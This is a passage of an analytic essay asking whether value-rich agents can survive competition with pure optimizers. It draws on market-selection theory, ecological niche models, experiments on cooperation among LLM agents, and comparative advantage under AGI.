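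Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies they didn't understand. Researchers call an AI system *corrigible* if it lets its user correct and control it. Such a system may have to respect its user's mistakes, while a rival that pursues its own goal directly does not. Christiano answered that users wouldn't need to choose the strategy. They could tell the system to make money and keep them in control of it, and its judgement of which resources were worth having would reflect everything the rival knew. Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing described systems with much narrower instructions, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that the argument relied on narrow instructions to show that the system was safe and on broad ones to show that it could compete. Christiano said that the relevant preferences were those a user would have on reflection. The discussion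 became so confusing that another commenter listed six senses in which a preference might be short-term or long-term.

This last dispute is about engineering. If someone builds a system that reliably carries out the broad instruction, Dai's worry about copying would be much weaker. But some disadvantages come from the values themselves, and those would remain.

### Costs that waiting does not remove

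An agent can't postpone honesty until after the competition, as it could a holiday. If the Moores refuse to bribe the building inspector and the Grants are willing to, the Moores lose sites during the race, and being honest afterwards wouldn't satisfy the rule they care about. Strategy stealing comes from a tradition that judges actions by their results, and it suits agents who think that way, whereas an agent with moral constraints can copy fewer of its rivals' moves.

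The winning strategy may also cause harm that only the value-rich agent minds. For example, the fastest way to grow might involve workers who suffer, or a tyranny that leaves no one free to object. A value-rich agent that used this strategy would be producing what it most wanted to prevent, and later happiness might not make up for it. The success of free societies so far is limited evidence against this concern, because it covers only a century or two of human history and few of the arrangements that advanced technology might allow.

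An agent with fragile humans depending on it has a further disadvantage against a rival made entirely of machines. But the resources needed to protect them don't have to grow as fast as the agent's total resources. Shielding ten billion people might take a large part of one planet's resources but a tiny part of a galaxy's, unless the rival threatened them to extract concessions.

The resources needed to prevent value drift are harder to treat as fixed, because each new generation, copy or colony needs checking. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want can skip these checks. A pure optimizer may not need them either, since any of its descendants that began using resources for other things, such as music, would fall behind those that didn't.

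Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others, and an agent can't copy a rival's appeal without changing what it offers. This could favour either value-rich agents or pure optimizers, though most people would presumably rather join a movement that promised them good lives than one that promised only growth.

A rival may also win by thinking less. Suppose that the Moores spend ten years deciding whether their business is acceptable by their own standards and open no branches in that time, while the Grants grow at 5% a year without considering the question. The pause cuts the ratio of the Moores' capital to the Grants' to about 61% of what it would have been. If the Moores then grow at the same rate as the Grants, the ratio falls no further. An agent can therefore stop once to reflect and still compete in a long contest, provided that the early years don't decide it. Stopping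 to reflect before every expansion would leave a permanent gap in growth rates.

Anyone who argues from these examples can choose the rival, which is an unfair advantage. We can imagine a rival to almost any agent that lacks its particular burden, so some possible set of values almost certainly has an advantage over good ones. But real rivals may have scruples and dependants of their own, and a perfectly suited opponent may never arise. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes a similar point that the economist Armen Alchian made about firms in 1950: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". This is a reason for hope when there are few competitors, but a weaker one when trillions of agents copy and alter themselves, because more of the possible rivals will then exist.

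### Patience and survival in markets

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley study a formal version of this contest, in which agents compete by saving and trading. They prove that when markets are complete, a consumer's long-run survival depends entirely on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs. Markets are *complete* if people can trade claims on consumption at every future date and in every possible circumstance. A consumer *vanishes* if their consumption tends to zero.

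Economists measure patience with a *discount factor*, β. Someone with a β of 0.95 gives enjoyment a year from now 95% of the weight of enjoyment today. Take two traders who agree about the chances of every event and who each get utility log *c* from consuming an amount *c* in a year. Trader *i* chooses a plan that maximizes

the sum over all years *t* of β*ᵢ*ᵗ × log *cᵢ*(*t*)

within what the trader's wealth can buy at market prices *p*(*t*). At the best plan, the last dollar spent on each year's consumption adds the same utility, which requires

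β*ᵢ*ᵗ / *cᵢ*(*t*) = *mᵢ* × *p*(*t*),

where *mᵢ* is a constant that is smaller for a richer trader. Both traders face the same prices, so dividing one equation by the other eliminates *p*(*t*) and leaves

*c*₁(*t*)/*c*₂(*t*) = (*m*₂/*m*₁) × (β₁/β₂)ᵗ.

Uncertainty doesn't change the result, because the agents' equal beliefs cancel in the same way. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the ratio falls by about 1% a year and halves about every 66 years.

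In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) describe the behaviour that produces the formula. A trader with log utility consumes a share 1 − β of their wealth each year and invests the rest, so the two traders here consume 5% and 4%. This nearly reproduces the gap between the Moores and the Grants without assuming a fixed rate of spending. The traders set their own plans, and the less patient one chooses to give up some future consumption to consume more now.

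The formula doesn't depend on what the traders consume. If one spends everything on orchestras and the other on paperclips, the ratio between them never changes as long as they are equally patient. A taste for leisure need not ruin an agent either. Suppose the Moores earn 20% less than the Grants every year because they take afternoons off, but are just as patient. With log utility, they consume 20% less than the Grants every year and fall no further behind, because their leisure replaces other consumption instead of saving.

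Complete markets also remove the neutral drift that threatened equal competitors in the ecologists' models. Traders who agree about the odds can insure one another against fires and lucky recipes, so luck doesn't change the ratio between them.

All of this helps value-rich agents against rivals that eventually want to consume something, but not against a pure optimizer, which in effect saves 100% of its wealth for ever. The wealth of a trader who saves 96% would halve relative to the optimizer's every 17 years. As in the bakery arithmetic, a lower constant rate of spending only delays the outcome. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey that also covers traders who follow fixed rules, reports that the market favours whichever rule makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest. A rule that combines the highest saving rate with investments matched to the true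 probabilities achieves this.

In *Evolved Preferences*, a message to an internet mailing list, Robin Hanson (1997) drew on Blume and Easley's earlier work to predict a far future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians". A *Bayesian* revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Hanson called them asexual because he expected minds to pass on their traits by means other than sexual reproduction.

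Accurate beliefs can make up for some impatience. When events in different years are independent, Blume and Easley give each trader a *survival index*, which is log β minus the *relative entropy* of the trader's beliefs. Relative entropy measures how far the beliefs are from the truth, as the average amount by which the log of the true probability exceeds the log of the probability the trader assigned. Anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes. A trader with a β of 0.96 who thinks that a fair coin lands heads 57% of the time has about the same index as a trader with a β of 0.95 and correct beliefs. The Moores could therefore have a somewhat larger appetite for music and still survive if they were better forecasters than the Grants. They couldn't count on this against a rival whose forecasts were already as good as the evidence allowed.

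### Growth, debt and missing markets

The theorem applies to a finite number of traders who live forever. Each discounts the future at a constant rate and values extra consumption more and more as their own consumption approaches zero. The total available for consumption must stay between fixed limits. The proof uses the ratio of the values that two traders place on a little more consumption. If that ratio rises without limit, either one trader's consumption is approaching zero or the other's is growing without limit. The upper limit on the total rules out the second possibility.

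When the economy grows, the shape of a trader's utility function also affects its survival. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley consider traders whose utility from consuming *c* is *c*^δ/δ, where δ is below 1. Log utility corresponds to δ = 0, and when δ is close to 1, doubling consumption nearly doubles utility. Growth at a rate *g* adds δ × *g* to a trader's survival index. For two traders with log utility, this extra term is zero, so the ratio still changes as (β₁/β₂)ᵗ. The less patient trader's consumption may rise in absolute terms even as its share shrinks toward zero.

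Suppose instead that the trader with a β of 0.95 has a δ of 0.5, and the one with a β of 0.96 has log utility. If the economy grows faster than about 2.1% a year, the less patient trader ends up with almost everything. People with a high δ don't mind consuming mostly late, when there is more to consume, so growth leads them to save more. Someone who thinks twice as many happy lives are twice as good is close to this type, unlike someone who wants a steady supply of music every year and gets little from a sudden abundance. So even when two agents are equally patient, their values can affect which one survives, because some valued things keep and accumulate better than others.

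Incomplete markets can reverse the result in other ways. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset may bid up its price so far that traders with correct beliefs prefer to consume now and invest less. Blume and Easley explain that this choice is rational but can still eliminate the traders who make it. The 2008 survey describes an example by Beker and Chattopadhyay, with only money and one risky asset, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs disappears. Even with complete markets, the result depends on the form of traders' preferences. Jaroslav Borovička has found a more general form under which traders with different beliefs can both survive.

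Missing markets can also protect impatient traders. In Blume and Easley's model, every trader receives new income every year forever, but impatient traders' consumption still falls to zero because they sell their future income in advance. If nobody could borrow against future income, they could always consume at least that year's income, even if they owned no capital. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge whether borrowing limits or transaction costs make people better off when their beliefs differ.

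Complete markets also require that people keep promises made centuries earlier and that nobody steals. The model assumes both without including police or courts to enforce them. Without enforcement, the Grants may be unable to collect a debt from the Moores' great-grandchildren, which helps the Moores. But the Moores may also be unable to protect their income, the only thing that kept them from vanishing.

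Firms face a further problem because they can't insure themselves against every loss. The 2008 survey describes work by Dutta and Radner on firms that try to maximize the value of the dividends they pay their owners. Such a firm pays out any reserves above some limit, so a long enough run of bad luck will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually. Firms that pay out less have a chance of lasting forever. A value-rich agent that spends everything above a fixed reserve takes the same risk, even if it has no competitors.

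### Selection for work and saving

Natural selection can change which preferences exist, while market selection moves wealth between agents whose preferences stay the same. Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population that grows until resources limit it. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that maximize reproduction in their environment, and the population is the largest that the environment can sustain. People who want more leisure than is best for reproduction leave too few descendants for their tastes to last.

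But the survivors save only part of their output. They act as if they gave every generation equal weight, so they follow the *golden rule* of saving, which produces the highest level of consumption that all generations can maintain. In a textbook economy where 1% more capital raises output by a third of 1%, the golden rule is to save a third of output. If people saved everything, they would starve, and if they saved 60%, each generation would consume about a fifth less than under the golden rule, because they would use so much of their output to maintain buildings and machines.

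The model appears to secure a place for consumption, but the economist Jason Collins points out in *Consumption and fitness* (2011) that it assumes consumption and reproductive success go together. This is plausible for food and medicine, but a machine that copies itself needs electricity, and nothing in the model would lead it to keep a concert hall. Selection preserves the consumption that helps an agent compete, and the model doesn't settle how much art or friendship does so.

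The prediction fits existing societies poorly. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires, while saving in Asian countries comes closer and may sometimes exceed it. The model may omit something important, such as risks that affect a whole population at once, or selection may not have had time to adapt people to modern conditions. If selection has lagged, a taste for present consumption has survived only because human generations are long, and selection would remove it much sooner from software that copies itself in an hour.

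Hansson and Stuart also found that selection favours different tastes for work, saving and consumption in different environments. Collins explains that a harsh environment favours people who like to work and accumulate capital, so a sparse population has a lot of capital per head. The amount of leisure that competition allows therefore varies between environments, even among populations that selection has fully shaped.

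Britain's landowners, who valued leisure, seem to have lost ground to a more patient middle class. *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2008) tries to explain why middle-class industrialists replaced the landed aristocracy as the dominant economic group. In Doepke and Zilibotti's theory, parents shape their children's tastes to suit the family's source of income. Craftsmen and merchants taught patience and hard work because their occupations rewarded both, while landowners could live on rents and cultivated a taste for leisure. Doepke and Zilibotti argue that these attitudes made little difference until industrialization, when they helped determine who succeeded.

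This theory was built to fit one episode, in which the aristocrats lost their dominance but did not disappear. Its mechanism also differs from selection. If parents teach whatever their income rewards, the grandchildren of a successful industrialist may grow up on dividends and learn to love leisure. The Grants would then produce new Moores, as long as their values could change with their circumstances, but the values of a machine built to preserve its goals might not change this way.

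Modern economic competition has not so far eliminated leisure. Boppart and Krusell (2016) report in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* that hours worked in the United States and other countries have fallen by a little under half a percent a year, which roughly halves them over 150 years. They argue that stable preferences can explain the trend, since people choose more free time as they grow richer. But nearly everyone took part in this decline. It shows that people take more leisure when their competitors do the same, and is weak evidence about what would happen if one large group put every additional hour into growth.

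### When competition never ends

Waiting works if there is a date after which spending is safe. Without one, an agent that cares only about the total amount of music faces the same choice every year. At a 5% return, a concert given up now pays for 1.05 concerts next year. If the agent gives the future full weight and always follows this reasoning, it grows as fast as the pure optimizer because it behaves the same way, but it never hears any music. If it discounts the future enough to start spending at a constant rate, it falls behind.

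If the economy keeps growing, an agent can compromise by spending on its values now and gradually reducing the share of its wealth that it spends. Suppose that the Moores and the Grants start with equal capital, and that the Moores' spending on music initially lowers their growth by one percentage point. The share of their wealth that they spend then halves every fifty years. Their total loss is finite, so their capital levels off at about 49% of the Grants'. They still buy more music every year, because their wealth grows faster than the share they spend declines. In the long run their spending rises by about 3.6% a year, without limit.

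This depends on endless growth. Once resources stop growing, the same schedule cuts the amount of music roughly in half every fifty years. The schedule also works only for things that money buys. Leisure, for example, is a share of the day, which economic growth doesn't lengthen. A family that began with four free hours and halved them every fifty years would have less than four minutes left after three centuries.

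Waiting is risky even when its end is in sight. In *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, Collins lists reasons why evolution might favour some impatience, including death and the chance that a future benefit never arrives. An institution or a machine might not die of old age, but its goals could still change. If an agent has a 0.5% chance each year of coming to want growth for its own sake, the chance that it still wants music after 200 years is about 37%. A pure optimizer has no equivalent risk because it isn't postponing any other goal.

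Much of what people value also loses value when they postpone it. If resources grow at a rate *r* and the value of a postponed good decays at a rate *d*, waiting *T* years multiplies what the agent gets by e^((*r* − *d*)*T*). For someone who wants as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind when they occur, *d* is close to zero, so a long delay loses little. The value of a recorded symphony decays almost as slowly. But a parent who works through a daughter's childhood can't get those years back, and someone whose friend has ten years to live can't postpone an evening together until the end of a hundred-year competition. For these goods *d* is larger than *r*, so the Moores must either spend resources on them during the competition or go without.

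## Would competition itself preserve friendship, play and art?

A friend the Moores spend an evening with may later lend them an oven when theirs breaks. The bakery arithmetic leaves out this benefit and counts the evening as a pure loss. If enough of what people value makes up for the time and money spent on it in this way, competition would preserve some of it, and even the Grants would invest in it.

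Millidge argues that competition produced these values in the first place. Humans evolved while competing for scarce resources, as other species did, and the survivors were capable of love. On this account, affection and friendship evolved because animals do better when they help each other through bad times. Play and curiosity lead animals to explore, so they keep learning after they have found one way to feed themselves. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone who is becoming powerful enough to ignore the rest. Human societies later turned these drives into teachable ideas, such as duty and justice, which helped larger groups cooperate.

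Many other mammals have similar drives, so Millidge thinks societies of competing machines might develop something like them too. In the talk, Millidge also questions whether relief from competition protects values, because agents with resources to spare tend to drift at random, and most directions lead to things that nobody values.

Machines might also cooperate without having such values. Millidge describes a rule like "thou shalt not steal" as a shortcut for agents that can't work out, case by case, whether stealing would benefit them. A machine with enough computing power could work it out every time. If machines could read one another's thoughts, cheating might become impossible, and the values that now discourage it would have no use. Cooperation also depends on conditions such as repeated meetings and roughly equal power.

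### Friends and allies

In a comment on Millidge's talk, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from cooperating because it pays off. A capable planner needs only the second motive. He adds that cooperating out of habit isn't friendship either, because people drop habits as soon as they stop being useful. For example, he used one kind of appointment calendar for five years, then switched after someone suggested a better one.

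A standard game, the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*, shows when the two motives lead to different choices. In each round, two partners choose whether to cooperate or cheat. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose a partner who is cheated once never cooperates again, and each round is followed by another with probability *q*. On average, staying loyal earns 3/(1 − *q*) points in total, while cheating at once earns 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Staying loyal therefore earns at least as much as cheating whenever *q* is at least a half.

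If *q* is 0.8, loyalty earns 15 points and cheating earns 9, so a pure optimizer cooperates. If *q* falls to 0.4, loyalty earns 5 points and cheating about 5.7, so a pure optimizer cheats. Someone who loves their partner may stay loyal anyway and give up about 0.7 points.

Real friendship can still have a competitive advantage. When *q* is 0.4, two pure optimizers each expect the other to cheat, so they cheat from the start and average about 1.7 points. Two friends who can recognize each other's loyalty earn 5 points. Affection helps them because it makes a promise believable, and it may have spread among humans partly for that reason. But machines might get the same 5 points without any affection, by showing each other programs that commit them to cooperate.

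Byrnes makes a similar argument about curiosity and play. A trial loaf that costs $100 and has a 5% chance of leading to a recipe worth $4,000 is worth $200 on average, so the Grants will bake it. They will stop once another trial costs more than it would earn on average, but a child at play has no such stopping point.

Other commenters on the talk accepted that machines may trust one another and form coalitions, but worried that the coalitions might exclude humans or consist of machines that experience nothing. One commenter compared them to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, but said a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another commenter thought that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. A defender of the talk conceded in reply that competition produces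 goodness only in some circumstances.

If Byrnes is right, competition can preserve friendly behaviour without preserving friendship.

### Populations of AI agents under selection

Several experiments have tested whether friendly behaviour spreads among agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma described above. In populations of 12, agents that scored well replaced others until only one of these three attitudes remained. The study ran each condition 500 times.

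When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompting style. Aggressive strategies won 2% to 27% of runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. When aggressive strategies started with eight of the twelve places and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake, they won 52% to 77% of runs. Chance alone would have given them 67%, and they fell short of that in nine combinations. Mistakes therefore removed much of cooperation's advantage but usually didn't reverse it. Every run continued until one attitude took over, so the experiment couldn't show coexistence.

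Cooperation is less common in large groups, where nobody can single out a cheat. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who told their AI assistants to favour either the group or themselves. The assistants played three games about shared resources, and users tended to copy those who earned more. After 2,000 generations, 18% to 56% of users still favoured the group when they played in fours, but only 9% to 19% did in groups of 64. Four cooperators sometimes end up together by chance, and their high earnings attract imitators, but a group of 64 almost never consists entirely of cooperators.

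Even the 9% may not show that cooperators can recover when rare, since 0.25% of users switched instructions at random in each generation. Under the experiment's copying rule, random switching alone would keep cooperators at about 9% if they earned less than other users by a twentieth of the possible range. The Grants' music-loving heirs had the same effect on the street.

A larger population can help cooperation if the groups stay small. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five models play a game in which six players pay into a fund and may lose their savings if it falls short of a target. From the results, they calculated which model would spread if agents copied high earners. In a population of six, the model that paid least spread most, because it always ended up richer than its neighbours. When the risk of losing savings was 90%, groups then met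 the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30, a model that paid exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk.

These models' generosity looks more like Byrnes's habits than like friendship. Four of the five paid in even when there was no risk and the money helped nobody. When Huynh and colleagues told the models, in one added sentence, that only their own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, though it still paid its share when there was a risk.

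Developers' choices also affect the dispositions that selection acts on. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models without any selection and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, cooperation persisted for 100 generations among 50 agents, but populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards cheating.

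*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that kept the richer half of 12 agents in each of ten generations. New agents saw the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Cooperation rose with one model and fell with another, but these trends may reflect the kinds of strategies each model tended to write, regardless of which earned the most.

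*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes a control for this problem. Its agents did arithmetic, and slightly altered copies of profitable agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt agents. One market paid 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and charged one unit for each token, or fragment of text, that an agent wrote. Over 25 rounds, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Without selection, accuracy did not fall and may have risen. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%.

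Accuracy disappeared from the first market, though nobody penalized it, because careful work used more tokens and buyers paid nothing for it. Art and leisure could disappear in the same way, although this experiment measured neither. Such short runs can detect only strong selection, because a type that shrinks by 1% a round relative to its rivals still has 78% of its initial relative size after 25 rounds.

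### Why a wasteful display can pay

Art may escape this fate if using up resources is itself useful. In *costly signalling*, an agent proves a hidden quality by doing something that would be too great a burden for an agent without it. Biologists often explain the peacock's tail this way, since a weak bird could not spare the energy to grow and carry one.

Suppose a miller sells flour on credit but can't tell sound bakeries from failing ones. Credit is worth $20,000 a year to either kind. Sponsoring a concert costs a sound bakery $10,000, but a failing bakery would have to borrow at very high rates, which raises its cost to $30,000. Only sound bakeries gain by sponsoring concerts, so the miller can take sponsorship as evidence that a bakery is sound, and even the Grants would pay for the music.

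The miller cares about the concert's expense, however, and burning the same amount of money would prove as much. Art has an advantage over burning money only if it also displays skill or pleases customers. If an accountant then offers a reliable audit for $500, the Grants will cancel the concert. The Moores can keep it, but they will spend $9,500 a year more than they need to. Machines that could inspect one another's code and accounts might easily prove many qualities to each other. Even without such checks, music that someone plays alone at home proves nothing to a lender.

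The closest experimental evidence concerns kindness. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated hunter-gatherers of four moral types, starting with two agents of each. Agents who helped everyone survived in all four runs where types were hidden, but in only four of the eight baseline runs, where types were visible. The paper connects this to costly signalling: when character is hard to judge, being willing to take a loss is a quick way to earn a good reputation. Agents whose types are visible would not need to prove their character this way. Four runs are weak evidence, though, since a type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive all four about 6% of the time.

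Selfish agents survived in only four of the 20 runs, but they were not pure optimizers. They had children but did not care for them, which is a poor way to increase their numbers. Agents who cared only for their relatives were closer to pure optimizers, and they survived most often in the baseline, partly because more generous agents helped them.

### What a world of pure optimizers might contain

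Even if competition removed everything that didn't help agents win, the survivors wouldn't necessarily be identical, mindless copies. Agents with clever rivals would have to keep learning and inventing, and their methods might remain varied. The value of such a world would depend on how closely the things people care about are tied to the abilities that help agents win.

Consciousness perhaps has the best chance of surviving competition. Nobody knows whether it requires anything beyond the ability to model oneself and one's surroundings. If it doesn't, capable optimizers would be conscious too. If it requires something extra that uses energy, selection could remove it.

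Pleasure seems less secure. Agents might feel it when they get what they want, but they might also pursue their goals without enjoying anything. Efficient things are sometimes beautiful, like a falcon's wing, but they can also be ugly, like a slaughterhouse. Cooperation would probably survive among agents that could help or harm one another, but kindness to the weak would have much less support. Competition also doesn't rule out war or suffering, and if pain made workers more productive, a pure optimizer would have no reason to spare them.

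### Which leisure, art and relationships would last

Competition rewards rest when tired workers make mistakes. Suppose the Moores' output peaks at 50 hours of work a week and is 10% lower at 40. If the loss grows with the square of the missing hours, working 49 hours lowers output by only 0.1%. With a 5% return, the ratio of their capital to the Grants' would take about 13,900 years to halve. The Moores could keep taking that hour off for a long time, though not forever. Software doesn't tire, so its first free hour may reduce output as much as its tenth.

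Art is safest where it attracts customers or proves something that can't be proved with fewer resources. It may also last where it uses almost no resources, as when a baker hums at work. A private concert that impresses nobody is among the first things a pure optimizer would cut.

Friendship probably survives competition better than play or art, because allies are useful in almost any contest that involves repeated dealings. But competition rewards friendships only insofar as they are useful alliances. The Moores' visits to an old friend who can no longer bake, lend or return a favour take time and earn them nothing. To keep visiting while living alongside the Grants, they need an income that competition from the Grants can't eliminate.

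## Can value-rich agents live on resources that optimizers do not contest?

The Moores could keep visiting their friend if part of their income came from something the Grants didn't use, or used badly. Ecologists study this kind of protection with *consumer–resource models*, which track both the number of competitors and the resources they live on.

### Two families and two kinds of bread

Cui and colleagues present a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur. With two resources, the number of members of type *i* changes at the rate

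dNᵢ/dt = eᵢNᵢ × (w₁cᵢ₁R₁ + w₂cᵢ₂R₂ − mᵢ).

R₁ and R₂ are the amounts of each resource still available. Each c is the rate at which one member takes up a resource, each w is the energy in a unit of that resource, and m is the energy a member needs to survive. The factor e converts any surplus energy into growth. The resources renew themselves, but they become scarcer as the consumers multiply.

On the street, the two resources could be unmet demand for white rolls and unmet demand for rye bread. For each unit of unmet demand, a Grant oven earns $3 a day from rolls and $1 from rye, while a Moore oven earns $1 from rolls and $3 from rye. Every oven costs $40 a day to run and replace. A Grant oven breaks even on takings of $40, but a Moore oven needs $50, because the Moores spend a fifth of their takings on music. Neither family grows or shrinks when

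3 × rolls + rye = 40

rolls + 3 × rye = 50,

which requires 8.75 units of unmet demand for rolls and 13.75 for rye.

A third family would add a third equation, and three equations in two unknowns almost never have a solution. For example, an oven that earned $2 from each kind of demand would take in $45 a day here. The third family would shrink if it needed more than that, or grow if it needed less, in which case at least one of the three families would eventually disappear. This is why the competitive exclusion principle allows no more types than resources at a steady state.

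A separate resource must also be large enough. If each kind of demand would build up to 50 units when nobody served it, the Moores end up with about 44% of the ovens. At 20 units they end up with 21%, and at 16 they disappear, even though some customers still prefer their bread.

Cui and colleagues add that the balance is stable only if each type draws more heavily on the resource that matters more to its own growth. The Grants could violate this condition without selling any rye, for instance if their delivery vans drove away enough of the Moores' customers. The balance would then be unstable, as it is when the two families sabotage each other.

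### The paradox of the plankton

Algae that drift in the sea need light, carbon dioxide and a few nutrients such as nitrogen, phosphorus and iron, yet a single water sample can contain dozens of species. In 1961, the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton. He suggested that conditions in the water change too often for competition to reach a steady state. If one species needs about a season to exclude another, the season may end first and give a different species the advantage.

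But changing conditions don't automatically save a weaker competitor. Suppose customers want rye one year and rolls the next, and a tenth of the street's ovens wear out each year, with the families competing for the vacant sites. In rye years each Moore oven wins four times as many vacant sites as a Grant oven, and in roll years only a fifth as many. When the Moores are rare, each of their ovens becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 ovens in a rye year and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 in a roll year, so they grow by about 20% every two years. If every oven wore out every year, they would shrink by 20% every two years, since 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and would die out.

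The Moores survive in the first case because long-lived ovens limit their losses in a bad year, while a good year can bring large gains. Ecologists call this the storage effect. Many species get through bad years as seeds, dormant cells or long-lived adults.

Space and predators can add more niches. Light is strongest near the surface of the sea, while nutrients are often more plentiful lower down, so species can specialize by depth. A virus that infects only one species of alga keeps that species' numbers down and leaves light and nutrients for the others.

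Millidge points out that some niches exist only because another species is present. In *cross-feeding*, one microbe lives on what another excretes. Some soil bacteria get their energy by turning ammonia into nitrite, and others by turning that nitrite into nitrate. In laboratory cultures fed only glucose, some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* have evolved to live partly on acetate released by other strains. This requires no goodwill, since the microbe supplying the food is only getting rid of waste.

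Li, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Niche and fitness differences determine invasion success and impact*, introduced three species of bacteria into tubes where one or two pond species were already established. They calculated niche differences from how much each species slowed the other's growth, so the measure included cross-feeding and every other cause of those differences. Niche differences explained the success of all three newcomers better than competitive ability did, while competitive ability better explained how much the newcomers disturbed the residents. The newcomers had only 48 hours to grow, so the result is more about getting established than about lasting coexistence.

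A single alga can't be good at everything, because energy it puts into one ability is unavailable for another. This tradeoff protects specialists from one another. A pure optimizer faces the same limit in any one machine or business, but it can own many of them. The Grants can copy the Moores' rye bakery without giving up their rolls, and their rye ovens would break even at $40 a day instead of $50.

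### Resources that convert into one another

Value-rich agents need a resource that optimizers can't learn to use as efficiently. Such a resource is hard to find, because energy, matter, computing power and money can all be converted into one another. Optimizers have no interest in a concert hall, for example, but they would want the land it stands on and the electricity that lights it.

MacArthur's model shows how convertibility affects the niche overlap, ρ. Let *q* be the amount that each family gets from its weaker resource, as a fraction of what it gets from its stronger one. When the two resources are equally valuable and renew in the same way,

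ρ = 2*q*/(1 + *q*²).

Even a fairly wasteful method of converting demand into income removes most of the protection. In the example of rolls and rye, *q* is a third and the overlap is 0.6, so under the spending rule for the crowded street, the share that the Moores can safely spend is just under 40%. If the families find ways to turn each kind of demand into the kind of income they want, so that *q* rises to a half, the overlap rises to 0.8 and the safe share falls to just under 20%. At a *q* of 0.9, the overlap is about 0.994 and the safe share is about half of one per cent.

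Some places might escape competition because they aren't worth exploiting. If optimizers can earn 5% elsewhere, they will ignore a site that returns 3%, and value-rich agents can have it. But as the better sites fill up, 3% may become the best return available, and optimizers will then compete for that site too. Better technology can also make a barren place profitable. And a place too poor for machines is unlikely to suit people, who need air, warmth and food as well as power.

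A reputation for honesty is harder to copy. Suppose a widow offers $50,000 a year to anyone who will look after $10 million in bonds. At 5% interest, the fees are worth $1 million to a pure optimizer, so it would do better to steal the bonds if nobody could catch it. The Moores wouldn't steal them, and the widow may pay extra for that. The Grants could still compete by depositing $10 million of their own as security or, if they were machines, by letting her inspect their code.

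Law can also reserve resources, but only while somebody upholds it. For example, a law can allow only people to serve on juries or ban construction in a nature reserve. In a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell said that rules reserving political and professional roles for humans seemed transitional. If political systems run by AI become much more efficient, Trammell expects them to outcompete the others.

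### What comparative advantage guarantees

People also own their labour, and the principle of *comparative advantage* appears to guarantee that they can sell it. David Ricardo argued in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. A country has a comparative advantage in work for which it gives up less of other things than its partner would, and each country gains by doing more of that work.

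Suppose a machine bakes ten times as fast as a person and keeps accounts a hundred times as fast. The person has a comparative advantage in baking. If the person bakes for ten hours, the machine can move one hour from baking to accounts, and both can gain.

Trade may still be possible, however, but earn the baker too little to live on. If a machine-hour uses 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity, the machine's owner won't pay the baker more than 1 kWh for ten hours of work that saves one machine-hour. A person needs about 2.3 kWh of food energy a day. To earn that, the baker would have to work 23 hours a day, without allowing for rent, clothes or the energy lost in growing food.

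Even this wage depends on the work being easy to use. If checking an hour of the baker's work takes six minutes of machine time, the check uses 0.1 kWh, which cancels the whole gain. Patel expects future production to be organized around machines that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people can't follow, so hiring a person may create more work than it saves.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares human workers to horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but they keep far fewer than they did before the car. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level.

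The baker would earn more if machines were scarce. In the example, an hour of machine time costs no more than its electricity. If a chip shortage raised that price to the equivalent of 50 kWh, ten hours of baking could earn up to 50 kWh, enough to buy food for about three weeks.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, develops this point in a model of an economy with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers. In the model, wages converge to at most the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker. Total wages still end up at least as high as before AGI, because otherwise a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI, produce what they used to and be better off.

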